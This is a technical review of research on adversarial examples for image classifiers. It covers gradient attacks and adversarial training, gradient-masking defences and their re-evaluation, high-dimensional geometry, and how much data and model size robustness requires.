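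Designers had deliberately made networks nearly linear so that they would train well. Common activation functions are straight lines over most of their range, which keeps gradients useful. Goodfellow and colleagues compared these networks with a radial basis function network, whose units respond only to inputs near a stored pattern. That network mislabelled 55.4% of the adversarial digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was only 1.2%. Such networks generalise poorly, however, and attempts to train deeper versions resulted in high training error.

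The linear view also offers an explanation of transfer. If the direction of a change is what matters, one direction can work over a broad region, and networks that learn similar weights from similar data will be vulnerable to the same one. To test this, Goodfellow and colleagues made adversarial examples for a maxout network and gave them to a linear classifier. When both models were wrong, they predicted the same digit 84.6% of the time. The figure was 54.3% when the radial basis function network replaced the linear classifier. Averaging the predictions of twelve maxout networks hardly helped, as a change aimed at all twelve still produced an error rate of 91.1%.

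### How straight is a network between two images?

Later work supports the linear explanation for networks with random weights. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (2021) proves what its title states, and *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) extends the proof to fully connected networks with more layers. Because these networks have no training data, the theorems show that vulnerability doesn't require a flaw in that data. They may not apply to trained networks, whose weights may have a different structure.

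*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linear explanation on trained networks. Networks with the common ReLU activation, which replaces negative numbers with zero, are made of many linear pieces. An image and its adversarial version lay on different pieces, and a line in the attack direction crossed more pieces than one in a random direction. The paper concludes that this falsifies the assumption behind the linear explanation, but it refutes only a strict version, in which the network is exactly linear between the two images. Counting pieces doesn't show how much a network departs from linear behaviour overall, because a curve made of a thousand short segments can be almost straight if all the segments have nearly the same slope.

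### Many steps, and the attempt to train against them

If the loss bends between an image and the edge of the budget, one long step can miss the worst change. Several short steps can follow the bend. Projected gradient descent, usually shortened to PGD, starts from a random point within the budget and repeats

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α × sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y))),

where L is the loss, α is the step size and Π moves any pixel value that has left the permitted range back to its edge. For example, take a pixel value of 100 with a budget of 8 brightness steps, so the permitted range is 92 to 108. Starting at 103 with a step size of 2, and with a gradient that keeps pointing up, the value goes to 105, then 107, then 109, which the projection reduces to 108. The attack recalculates the gradient after every step, so the same pixel may later move down again.

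Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used this attack to restate what training should achieve. Instead of the average loss on the images as they are, they proposed lowering the average loss on the worst version of each image:

minimise over θ the average of [maximum over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y)].

S is the set of permitted changes, such as those that alter no pixel value by more than ε. Researchers call this a min-max problem because the trainer adjusts the network to minimise the maximum loss an attacker can cause with a change in S. If that maximum is small enough for an image, no change in S can make the network misclassify it.

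Adversarial training alternates between the two parts. For each batch of images, the trainer runs the attack against the current weights, then updates the weights to lower the loss on the altered images. Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation, justifies this update if the loss is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum. Neither condition holds for these networks, but the loss on altered images fell steadily in the experiments.

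Goodfellow and colleagues had already trained a maxout network on an equal mix of ordinary and one-step adversarial images. This lowered its error on one-step attacks from 89.4% to 17.9% and slightly reduced its error on ordinary digits. However, Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on one-step attacks with a large budget resist only those attacks and have no robustness to PGD. The 17.9% is therefore weak evidence that the network would resist stronger attacks.

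A stronger attack might defeat PGD training in the same way. To see how likely this was, Mądry and colleagues attacked individual images, each from 100,000 random starting points. The attacks ended at many different points, in nearly perpendicular directions, but their final losses were almost the same, with no outliers. They conjectured that attacks using only the gradient would not find changes with a much higher loss than PGD does. They acknowledged that isolated points with a much higher loss might exist where such attacks rarely reach.

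Their results were the first substantial ones, and today they are mainly of historical interest.

| Test images | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| One-step attack | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| Strongest PGD attack they tried | 89.3% | 45.8% |

Without adversarial training, a network of the same design reached 99.2% accuracy on ordinary MNIST digits but only 6.4% under the one-step attack. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs, where the same design reached 95.2% with ordinary training. Some small networks trained against PGD gave every image the same label, although ordinary training made them accurate. The CIFAR-10 record for robust accuracy has risen since then, and the most robust model listed in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reaches 75.28% at the same perturbation budget.

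### Defences that only hid the gradient

Other researchers tried to protect networks without the heavy computation that adversarial training requires. Many of their defences seemed to work much better until someone attacked them differently.

Defensive distillation, an early defence, trains a network while dividing its scores by a constant T before turning them into probabilities. It then trains a second network of the same size to reproduce those probabilities with the same T. The second network skips the division when it is used. Defensive distillation reduced the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, then built attacks that succeeded against it on every image.

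Carlini and Wagner traced the apparent protection largely to rounding. With T = 100, the second network learns scores about 100 times larger than usual, to make up for the division. If two classes have scores that differ by 5, the lower one gets a probability of about 0.7%. If the scores differ by 500, its probability is about 10^−217, which a computer working with 32-bit numbers rounds to zero. The gradient usually rounds to zero as well, so an attack that follows it has no direction to move in. Carlini and Wagner's attacks avoid the rounding by comparing the scores directly. The adversarial examples they found were about as close to the original images as before, and the average distance did not depend on T.

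Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, showed how common this kind of mistake was. They re-evaluated nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018 that had no proof of robustness but were claimed to resist an attacker who knows both the network and the defence. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning that their design made the gradient useless for finding adversarial examples. The new attacks broke six of these completely and one partly.

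Some defences hid the gradient by adding an operation whose output changes in jumps. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of zeros and ones. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. It was designed to break the linearity that Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed for adversarial examples. A small change in the pixel usually leaves the row unchanged and occasionally flips a digit, so the gradient is zero or undefined. Athalye and colleagues kept the encoding when calculating the network's answer, but replaced it with a smooth ramp when calculating the gradient. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong at each step, but following it over many steps still leads to adversarial examples.

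Other defences used randomness. One rescaled each image to a random size and padded it with zeros at random before classifying it, so a gradient calculated for one size and position could be wrong for the next. The attack averaged the gradient over many random draws and found a change that worked for nearly all of them. A third group, including PixelDefend, first used a long repeated calculation to move the image towards a more probable one. Gradients tend to become extremely small or extremely large when calculated through so many steps. Approximating the gradient was again enough to defeat PixelDefend.

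| Defence | Benchmark | Accuracy under attack, as first reported | After re-evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Random rescaling and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| Image transformations such as compression and quilting | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
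| Adversarial training with PGD | CIFAR-10 | 45.8% | 47% |

Attacks on the image transformations had an l2 budget, and attacks on the other defences had an l-infinity budget of about 8 brightness steps. Only adversarial training kept its reported accuracy, allowing for small differences between the attacks. Adding thermometer encoding to it reduced accuracy sharply, to 30%, because the network had trained against a weak attack designed for the encoding and not on the strong adversarial examples it needed.

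### How to test a defence

A successful attack proves that a classifier fails on an image, but when an attack fails, a better one might still succeed. Any robust accuracy measured with attacks is therefore an upper bound on the true value. Athalye and colleagues point out that an attacker needs only one successful method to break a defence, while a defender has to show that none can succeed.

"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" lists several signs that an attack has failed for lack of a useful gradient. One is that the attack sometimes fails even when it may change the image without limit, since it could then replace the image altogether. Another is that allowing larger changes does not clearly increase the number of successes. It is also a sign if many small steps work less well than a single step, or if an attacker with full knowledge of the network does worse than one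 without it. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training showed this last sign in its inventors' own evaluation, where accuracy was 80% against an attacker with full knowledge but 67% against images made to fool a different network.

Athalye and colleagues also recommend that researchers define what the attacker may know and do, state a specific accuracy at a specific budget, and attack the finished defence with methods designed for it, which they call adaptive attacks. When researchers use several attacks, an image should count as correct only if the classifier withstands all of them. If one attack fools the classifier on half of the test images and a second fools it on the other half, each attack alone gives a robust accuracy of 50%, but an attacker who tries both succeeds on every image.

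Researchers adopted much of this advice, yet new defences kept failing. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examined thirteen defences from leading conferences and found all of them much weaker than reported, even though nearly all had originally been tested against adaptive attacks. The tools needed to break them already existed, but the original tests had often reused an attack that worked on an older defence without adjusting it to the new one. Simpler attacks usually did better, and no single attack would have broken all thirteen.

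Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) report in *AutoAdvExBench* that later analysis had shown more than thirty peer-reviewed defences to be ineffective. Tramèr and colleagues had concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, and the benchmark tests how far AI agents can carry out such attacks from a paper and its code. In the paper's final version, the strongest combination of agents broke 87% of defences rewritten as simple exercises, but only 37% of defences in researchers' original code.

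## 2018: how errors can be rare and still lie close to every image

Attacks kept succeeding because nearly every image had an error close by, which is hard to reconcile with a low error rate. Szegedy and colleagues had compared adversarial examples to the rational numbers, which take up no length on the number line but come arbitrarily close to every point on it. In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) turned the comparison into a classifier that separates positive from negative numbers and is right on every irrational number and wrong on every rational one. A number picked at random from an interval is irrational with probability 1, so the classifier's error rate is zero, yet every number has errors arbitrarily close to it.

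Like the example of 1,000 narrow strips, this classifier proves that errors can be rare and still lie close to every input. But Tanay and Griffin objected that it doesn't explain why a network would learn such a strange rule. It also can't be taken literally, because computers store only rational numbers and this classifier would get all of them wrong. A convincing explanation needs rules that training could plausibly produce.

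### Boundaries that lean into thin directions

Tanay and Griffin base their own explanation on the fact that images vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. A classifier's boundary can lean far into a direction of little variation without changing many labels.

Suppose inputs have two coordinates, normally distributed around zero with standard deviations of 1 and 0.001, and two linear classifiers have weight vectors 9 and 81 degrees from the first axis. The classifiers disagree on only 0.2% of inputs, but the distance from the input (1, 0) to the boundary is 0.99 for the first and 0.16 for the second. The shortest change that moves this input across the second boundary is almost entirely in the second coordinate. It shifts that coordinate by about 150 standard deviations, which puts the input far outside the data.

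Tanay and Griffin found such tilting in linear classifiers trained to tell 3s from 7s in MNIST. They measured the angle between a classifier's weight vector and the line joining the average 3 to the average 7. The angle was about 4 degrees with a strong penalty on large weights and about 83 degrees with a weak one. The test error was lowest at a penalty between these two. As the penalty weakened from there, the training error approached zero, the test error rose, and the changes that fooled the classifier looked more like fine noise, as they do for deep networks. Tanay and Griffin therefore conjectured that deep networks have adversarial examples because they overfit, that is, they fit accidents of their training sample.

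### Two spheres in 500 dimensions

An experiment with practically unlimited data counts against overfitting as a general explanation. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018; first released as *Adversarial Spheres*) introduces a task in which every point lies on one of two spheres with the same centre, and the classifier must tell which. The spheres have radii 1 and 1.3. Checking whether a point is more than 1.15 from the centre classifies every point correctly, and no change shorter than 0.15 can fool this rule.

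Gilmer and colleagues trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers on 50 million different points in 500 dimensions. It made no errors on 20 million new points. They then attacked it with PGD, moving the point back onto its own sphere after every step so the result was always a valid example with the same true label. Starting from random points on the inner sphere, the attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18. The closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. The attack eventually stopped finding errors in fewer than 100 dimensions.

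The errors on the spheres lie inside the support of the training distribution, so an attacker can find them without leaving that distribution, even though they are too rare to turn up in a sample.

A simpler network shows how this can happen. It assigns a point to the outer sphere if

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² > 1,

where the z's are the point's coordinates after a rotation and the α's are coefficients that the network learns. The network is perfect exactly when every coefficient lies between 1/1.3², or about 0.59, and 1. After training on a million points, it made no errors on 20 million fresh ones, although well over half of its coefficients were outside this range. On a random point of the inner sphere, each squared coordinate is about 1/500, so the sum is close to the average coefficient, and values that are too high cancel values that are too low. Now take a coefficient of 1.2 and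 the point that has a 1 in that coordinate and zeros elsewhere. The sum is 1.2, so the network gives the wrong label, but random points almost never look like this.

With unlimited data, this network did find a perfect solution. In another run, Gilmer and colleagues started it with all its coefficients in the correct range. Errors appeared within 1,000 training steps, while the average loss on test points kept falling.

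### Why a cap is the best case

Gilmer and colleagues also proved a theorem that holds for any model, however it was trained. If a model mislabels a share μ of the inner sphere in n dimensions, the average distance from a random point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n.

Here Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) is the number of standard deviations above the mean that a normally distributed value exceeds with probability μ. For μ = 1%, it is 2.33.

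The proof uses an isoperimetric inequality. The best-known example is that, among all shapes in the plane with the same area, the circle has the shortest boundary. On a sphere, the region of a given area that is farthest on average from the other points is a cap, the piece removed by one flat cut. Errors that cover 1% of the sphere are therefore farthest from the other points, on average, when they all lie in one cap around a pole.

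In high dimensions, even this cap reaches almost to the equator. The squares of a point's n coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages 1/n, and a random point's height above or below the equator is typically about 1/√n. In 500 dimensions that is 0.045, and about 95% of the surface lies within 0.09 of the equator. A cap covering 1% of the surface begins at a height of 2.33 × 0.045, or about 0.10. Most points therefore need to move only about 0.10 to reach it, while two random points are about 1.41 apart.

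| Dimensions | Height at which a cap with 1% of the surface begins | Height for a cap with a millionth of the surface |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.999998 |
| 500 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| 150,528 | 0.006 | 0.012 |

The last row has as many dimensions as a common ImageNet input has values. In the two larger spaces, making errors 10,000 times rarer only about doubles the distance to them.

Gilmer and colleagues compared this limit with 60 trained models. The models covered three network designs, the largest with 29 million weights, and training sets from 1,000 points up to an unlimited supply. Whenever errors were common enough to count, the average distance to the nearest error was close to the largest possible for that error rate. The network with no errors in 20 million samples fell a little short of the limit. Its error rate on the inner sphere was probably below 3 in 10 million. A cap covering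 that fraction of the sphere would be about 0.22 away on average, but the measured distance was 0.18.

For the spheres, this answers Tanay and Griffin's question about the rational numbers. One flat cut is enough to produce errors that are rare yet close to nearly every point, so no strange rule is needed. The result also means that any model for this task can become much more robust only by making far fewer errors.

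### One gradient step on an untrained network

The isoperimetric argument explains why errors are close by but, as *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* points out, not why they are so easy to find, often with a single step along the gradient. Theorems about networks with random weights address this second question.

The simplest such network has two labels and one random weight vector w, and it chooses the label by the sign of w·x. If each of the d weights has a standard deviation of 1, w·x is typically about as large as the length of x, while w has a length of about √d. The distance from x to the boundary is therefore about 1/√d of the length of x, and the gradient points straight towards the boundary or straight away from it. With 150,528 inputs, the distance is about 1/388, or 0.26%, of the length of x.

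*Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Random Deep Neural Networks* (2020) reports the same 1/√d scaling in attacks on deep networks with random weights. Early proofs for fully connected networks required each layer to be narrower than the one before. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (2021) replaced this requirement with a much milder one, and the 2022 theorem for general activations removed all conditions on width.

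Convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in an image, took longer to analyse. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) proved that they have adversarial examples too, but not at the smallest possible distance, and the proof doesn't provide a way to find them. In February 2026, Daniely and Mehalel resolved both limitations in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, proving that a single gradient step flips the network's answer on a given input with at least 95% probability. If most of the input's values are well away from zero, the step's length relative to the input is about 1/√d, up to a constant that depends on the architecture, which is essentially the smallest distance possible.

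The proof combines three facts, each of which holds with high probability. The output at the starting point is at most some constant a in size, the gradient there has a length of at least C, and within a distance of 2a/C the gradient changes by at most C/3. An attacker who keeps following the gradient over that distance therefore always has a slope of at least 2C/3 and changes the output by at least

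(2a/C) × (2C/3) = 4a/3.

This is more than *a*, so the sign flips. The argument for a single straight step is slightly more technical. For random networks, the third fact makes the linear explanation precise.

Daniely and Mehalel assume that the network has a fixed number of layers and that width does not grow too much from one layer to the next. The activation function must be smooth, which excludes ReLU but allows smooth versions of it. They conjecture that the result also holds for ReLU. The theorem covers networks with independent Gaussian weights, a standard starting point for training, but not trained networks. A random network with two labels is right only about half the time, so a boundary close to a given input is less surprising than it would be in an accurate network.

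### Real images don't fill a sphere

The number of pixels is a poor guide to how vulnerable an image classifier must be. Tanay and Griffin enlarged MNIST's 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels. Fooling a linear classifier on 99% of the digits took an average change of about 0.16 per pixel at both sizes. On a sphere, 51 times as many dimensions would bring the errors about seven times closer relative to the size of the input. The extra pixels in the enlarged images mostly repeated their neighbours, so they added few new ways for the digits to vary.

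Gilmer and colleagues checked their theorem against MNIST. They made a flat cut perpendicular to the direction in which digits vary most, separating off a region that held 1% of the digits. The average distance from a digit to this region was 6.59. An ordinary convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors only 1.3 away on average. A cut perpendicular to a direction of little variation gave a region that held only 0.01% of the digits but was 0.084 away on average. So for digits, unlike for the sphere, the distance to the nearest error depends heavily on where the errors are. It is shortest when they lie along a direction of little variation, the kind a tilted boundary leans into.

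Measuring this for other benchmarks requires a more general quantity. For any region that contains at least a share α of the images, we can measure the share of images that lie inside it or within a distance ε of it. The concentration function h(α, ε) is the smallest such share across all these regions. If changes of size up to ε never alter the true label, a classifier with an error rate of α has an error rate of at least h(α, ε) under attack. A distribution is highly concentrated if h is close to 1 even for small α and ε, and in that case every imperfect classifier is fragile.

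In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) estimated h from samples. They grouped the most densely packed training images into clusters, drew a box around each cluster and treated everything outside the boxes as the error region. In *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021) instead treated everything on one side of a flat cut as the error region. On a 784-dimensional Gaussian distribution for which the exact answer is 84.13%, their method gave 84.18%.

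| | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Error region outside boxes | 1.15% grows to 7.24% | 5.94% grows to 18.13% |
| Error region beyond a flat cut | 1.25% grows to 1.75% | 5.22% grows to 6.28% |
| Network trained against PGD | 1.20% grows to 10.70% | 12.70% grows to 52.96% |

The first figure in each pair is the error rate on unaltered images, and the second is the error rate under attack. The CIFAR-10 network has a higher error rate on unaltered images than the two regions, but this explains only part of the gap. Mahloujifar and colleagues searched for a region with a similar error rate and found one that grew from 14.22% to 29.21%. Apart from sampling error, the figures for the regions can only overstate concentration, because there may be other regions that grow less. Prescott and colleagues concluded that concentration is not an important cause of the failures on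 these benchmarks.

However, a classifier that errs only beyond the flat cut would have to label every other image correctly, and perhaps no training method can produce one. Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, also objected that the concentration function ignores labels. If the data form two Gaussian clusters, one for each class, the best error region is at the far end of one cluster, where any sensible classifier would be right.

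Zhang and Evans studied where real classifiers err using CIFAR-10H, a dataset in which several people labelled each CIFAR-10 test image. Leading classifiers tended to err on images whose labels people disagreed about. When Zhang and Evans considered only error regions with similarly uncertain labels, the estimated limit on robustness was much lower. They suggested that ambiguous images may explain more of the failures of adversarially trained networks than concentration does. But their limit applies only to classifiers that err on ambiguous images, and ambiguity cannot explain why ordinary networks also fail on altered copies of clear images.

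Rare errors can therefore lie close to nearly every input, and they must if the data are spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere. MNIST and CIFAR-10 leave much more room to keep errors away from most images, and the geometric argument does not explain why training fails to use that room.

### Turning an accurate classifier into a robust one

One way to use that room would be to repair an accurate classifier. A simple method is randomised smoothing, which gives an image the label the classifier most often gives noisy copies of it. But smoothing can make a perfect classifier much less accurate. Suppose the data fill two discs of radius 1, centred 2 units to the left and right of the origin, and a classifier labels the left disc "left" and everything else "right". With noise of standard deviation 1.5, most noisy copies of any point on the left disc fall outside it. The smoothed classifier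 therefore labels everything "right" and is wrong half the time.

Głuch and Urbanke (2019), in *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one*, avoid this by taking a vote only among real data. If the two classes are at least a distance D apart, their method divides the space into cells less than D across, so no cell contains data from both classes. It gives each cell the label that the original classifier assigns to most of the data in it. This label can be wrong only if the original classifier errs on at least half of the cell's data, so the error rate at most doubles. A perturbation can change the answer only if it crosses a cell boundary, and placing the cells at random makes any given input likely to lie some distance from the nearest boundary.

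The protected distance is tiny in high dimensions. In the two-sphere task, the spheres are 0.3 apart, and a cube with a diagonal of 0.3 in 500 dimensions has sides of 0.013. Each point lies between 500 pairs of walls, so the method can guarantee that 99% of points stay inside their cubes only if perturbations are no longer than about 0.00000013. Głuch and Urbanke also use cells carved from balls, which improves the protected distance from a multiple of 1/d^1.5 to a multiple of 1/d. This still shrinks faster than the distance to a spherical cap, which falls like 1/√d. Their method also needs unlabelled examples in nearly every cell that matters, and the number of cells can grow exponentially with the dimension.

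The guarantee is much better when the data lie on a smooth, low-dimensional surface. If the surface's shape meets certain conditions, its dimension replaces the number of inputs in the formula. Głuch and Urbanke give the example of two intersecting circles in a plane, one for each class. The protected distance for these circles is the same whether the surrounding space has three dimensions or 150,528.

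## 2018 to 2026: how much data and how large a network robustness needs

Classifiers for MNIST and CIFAR-10 could be far more robust than the ones training produces. The gap may exist because the training sets are too small or because the networks are. Since 2018, theorists have examined both possibilities by calculating how much data and how large a network a robust classifier would need, at minimum, in simplified tasks.

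The suspicion that robustness needs more data came from an adversarially trained network whose robustness did not carry over to new images. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, trained the network on CIFAR-10. Under attack, it classified all its training images correctly but only 47% of test images. Without an attack, it classified about 87% of test images correctly.

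### One example for accuracy, eight for robustness

Schmidt and colleagues looked for the same effect in a task simple enough to analyse fully. It has two equally common classes with labels y = +1 and y = −1, and each example has the form

x = yθ + σz.

Here θ is the centre of the positive class, a list of d numbers with a Euclidean length of about √d. The negative class has its centre at −θ. The term z is independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 in each coordinate. The learner isn't given θ but can estimate it with w, the average of y × x over n training examples. The classifier then predicts the sign of w·x.

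Suppose d is 160,000, about the number of values in an ImageNet input, every coordinate of θ is 1 or −1, and σ is 10. The noise in each coordinate is ten times the signal, but a single training example is still enough for high accuracy. Each coordinate of the resulting w is wrong by about 10, but on a new example these errors push the score up about as often as down, so they largely cancel. For a positive example, the score averages 160,000 with a standard deviation of about 40,000, so it has the wrong sign about 0.003% of the time.

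Suppose an attacker can now change each coordinate by up to 0.25, a fortieth of the noise. As in Goodfellow and colleagues' analysis of linear classifiers, the best attack lowers the score by 0.25 times the sum of the weights' absolute values. The average absolute weight is about 8, nearly all of it estimation error, and the attack makes these errors add up across all 160,000 coordinates. The average score therefore falls by 0.25 × 8 × 160,000 = 320,000, from 160,000 to −160,000, and the classifier gets 99.997% of examples wrong.

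Averaging n examples makes the estimation errors √n times smaller. The attack still succeeds about 55% of the time with four examples, but only about 0.2% of the time with eight.

Schmidt and colleagues proved how this gap grows with the dimension d. They let σ grow in proportion to d^(1/4), which keeps the ordinary task about equally hard. One example is then enough for an ordinary error of 1% in any dimension. For a robust error of 1%, a constant times ε²√d examples are enough, where ε is the perturbation budget, provided ε is at most 1/4 and not extremely small. For a fixed ε, this number grows tenfold when the dimension grows a hundredfold.

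They also proved that no learning method could do much better. If θ is random, every method given fewer than about ε²√d / log d examples has an expected robust error of almost 50%. With so few noisy examples, the best estimate of each coordinate of θ is close to zero. As far as the learner can tell, new positive examples are centred on this estimate and new negative ones on its opposite. If every coordinate of the estimate is smaller than ε, an attacker can shift both groups to be centred on zero. The groups then look identical, so any classifier is wrong half the time on average. The same shift works against every learning method; similarly, adversarial examples for one network often fool another.

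The lower bound is of little use for inputs the size of a photograph. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) states the bounds with explicit constants. In a version of the task with σ = d^(1/4), one example brings the expected ordinary error down to at most a third. For a trillion dimensions and ε = 0.25, every method fails with 282 examples or fewer, while averaging 250,000 examples gives a robust error of at most 0.1%. For 160,000 dimensions, the same formula rules out success only with fewer than 0.3 examples, which is no restriction. The calculation with eight examples shows a gap at that size, but only for the averaging method.

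### Nearly black-and-white images are easier

An attacker can make one of two equally easy tasks much harder than the other. In Schmidt and colleagues' second model, every pixel is either +1 or −1, and each class has a fixed pattern that its examples match slightly more often than chance. With 160,000 pixels and a 55% chance that each one matches, a linear classifier that uses one training example as its weights again has an error rate of about 0.003%. Changing each pixel by 0.02 again raises the error rate to 99.997%. Linear classifiers need far more examples to resist such changes, and no linear classifier can resist changes above 0.15.

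A non-linear classifier can round each pixel back to +1 or −1 before computing the score. This undoes every change smaller than 1, so one example is enough for robustness too.

MNIST images are nearly black and white. When Schmidt and colleagues put a fixed thresholding layer at the front of an MNIST network, it needed far fewer training images to become robust. At ε = 0.1, adding the layer without adversarial training gave nearly the best robustness known at the time. The layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, whose pixels take many intermediate values.

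They also trained ordinary network designs on subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a benchmark of house-number photographs with more than 600,000 training images. On all three, the networks needed many more training images to reach a given accuracy under attack than to reach it without an attack. On SVHN, ordinary accuracy stopped improving with more images well before robust accuracy did. These results are the most direct evidence of a data shortage for real images, though they cover only particular networks and one training method.

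### Extra images without labels

The extra examples do not need labels. Carmon and colleagues proved this for the Gaussian task with self-training, which uses a first classifier to label new examples and then trains a second classifier on them. Suppose the first classifier labels two thirds of them correctly. In the average of y × x, the wrong third cancels half of the correct two thirds, leaving a vector about a third as long as θ that points in nearly the same direction. Only the direction matters for the sign of w·x. With enough unlabelled examples, the noise averages out, so robustness needs no more labels than ordinary accuracy does. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) proves a similar result, and *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (2019) shows that a single label can be enough.

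Irrelevant images greatly increase the amount of unlabelled data needed. If only a tenth of the unlabelled examples belong to the task and the rest are pure noise, the method of Carmon and colleagues needs ten times as many relevant examples, or a hundred times as many examples in total, as it would if all of them were relevant.

To test the idea on photographs, they added 500,000 unlabelled images to CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. Robust accuracy at 8/255 rose to 62.5%, compared with 55.4% for a leading method without the extra images. Ordinary training on the same enlarged set gave 96.4% accuracy on unaltered images and 0% under attack, so the extra data improved robustness only when combined with robust training. On SVHN, they removed the labels from 531,000 extra images and still gained 4 to 10 percentage points. Restoring the true labels added at most one more point.

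Generated images can also improve robustness. In *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021), Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues trained generative models on the original training set alone, and adding the generated images closed much of the robustness gap to training with additional photographs. Even random images from a Gaussian distribution helped somewhat. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021) gives three conditions that together are sufficient for generated images to help: the classifier that labels them is accurate, the generator rarely produces images that fool it, and realistic images appear often enough. Because the generator learned only from the original 50,000 photographs, its success suggests that adversarial training had not used all the information in them, and the number of examples doesn't show how much of that information training uses.

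### When more data widens a gap

Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images, and more training data does not always fix this. In *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) proved that more data can widen the difference in loss on unaltered test examples between a robustly trained linear classifier and an ordinary one. This gap is different from the one between robust and ordinary error.

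In their Gaussian task, each coordinate averages μ in the positive class and −μ in the negative class. Ordinary training gives every coordinate the largest weight allowed, with the sign of its average in the training data. Robust training does the same if that average exceeds ε in size. Otherwise it sets the weight to zero, because an attacker could reverse the coordinate's contribution.

If ε is larger than μ, more data makes the robust classifier more and more likely to ignore the coordinate while the ordinary classifier gets better at using it, so the gap grows with every added example. If ε is smaller than μ, both classifiers eventually use the coordinate and the gap closes, but it can widen first. When ε is 90% of μ and the noise is 20 times as large as μ, the gap widens for at least the first 1,800 examples. Chen and colleagues used a loss that is linear in the score, so these results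 do not translate directly into error rates.

### The worst case over all distributions

The Gaussian task shows that robustness can require more data for a particular distribution. Learning theory usually asks how many examples suffice for any distribution, given a class of models with a known VC dimension V. Two papers from 2026 found that robustness adds nothing to this number except possibly a constant factor. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, proved it for cases where some model in the class makes no errors under attack. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, proved it with and without that assumption. If such a model exists, a robust error of η with probability 1 − δ takes a constant times

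(V + log(1/δ)) / η

examples, whatever changes the attacker may make.

Adversarial training alone does not achieve this. Montasser, Hanneke and Nathan Srebro had earlier shown that minimising the training error under attack can fail completely, even for a class with a VC dimension of 1. Both new methods instead train many models robustly on random parts of the data and take a majority vote. An attacker may be able to fool each model on many images, but for most images, any one altered version fools only a minority of the models, so the vote is still correct. Montasser also proved that for some classes the number of models to train must grow exponentially with V, so these methods can take a lot of computation.

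These theorems are compatible with the gap in the Gaussian task, where ordinary learning is far easier than in the worst case. Linear classifiers with 160,000 inputs have a VC dimension of about 160,000, so the worst-case bound for both ordinary and robust learning is in the hundreds of thousands of examples or more. The one example and eight examples in the Gaussian task are both far below that bound. How much extra data robustness requires therefore depends on the distribution.

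### The law of robustness

A network may also be too small. Fitting n labels generally takes about n adjustable weights. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that fitting them smoothly takes about d times as many, where d is the dimension of the inputs. Smoothness here means a small Lipschitz constant, so that the output is nowhere steep. For a network with p weights, this constant L is at least about

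√(nd/p),

leaving out logarithmic factors and a factor that depends on how closely the network fits the labels.

The theorem has three conditions. First, the output must depend smoothly on the weights, and the weights must not be enormous. Second, the labels must be partly random, and the network must fit them more closely than the best possible predictor would, which means memorising some of the noise. Third, the inputs must come from a distribution with isoperimetry or a mixture of such distributions. Isoperimetry is the property that makes most points on a sphere close to a spherical cap. In the form used here, a function with Lipschitz constant L differs from its average by more than t with probability at most 2e^(−dt²/(2cL²)), where c is a constant. Smooth functions of many variables are therefore almost constant over most of the inputs.

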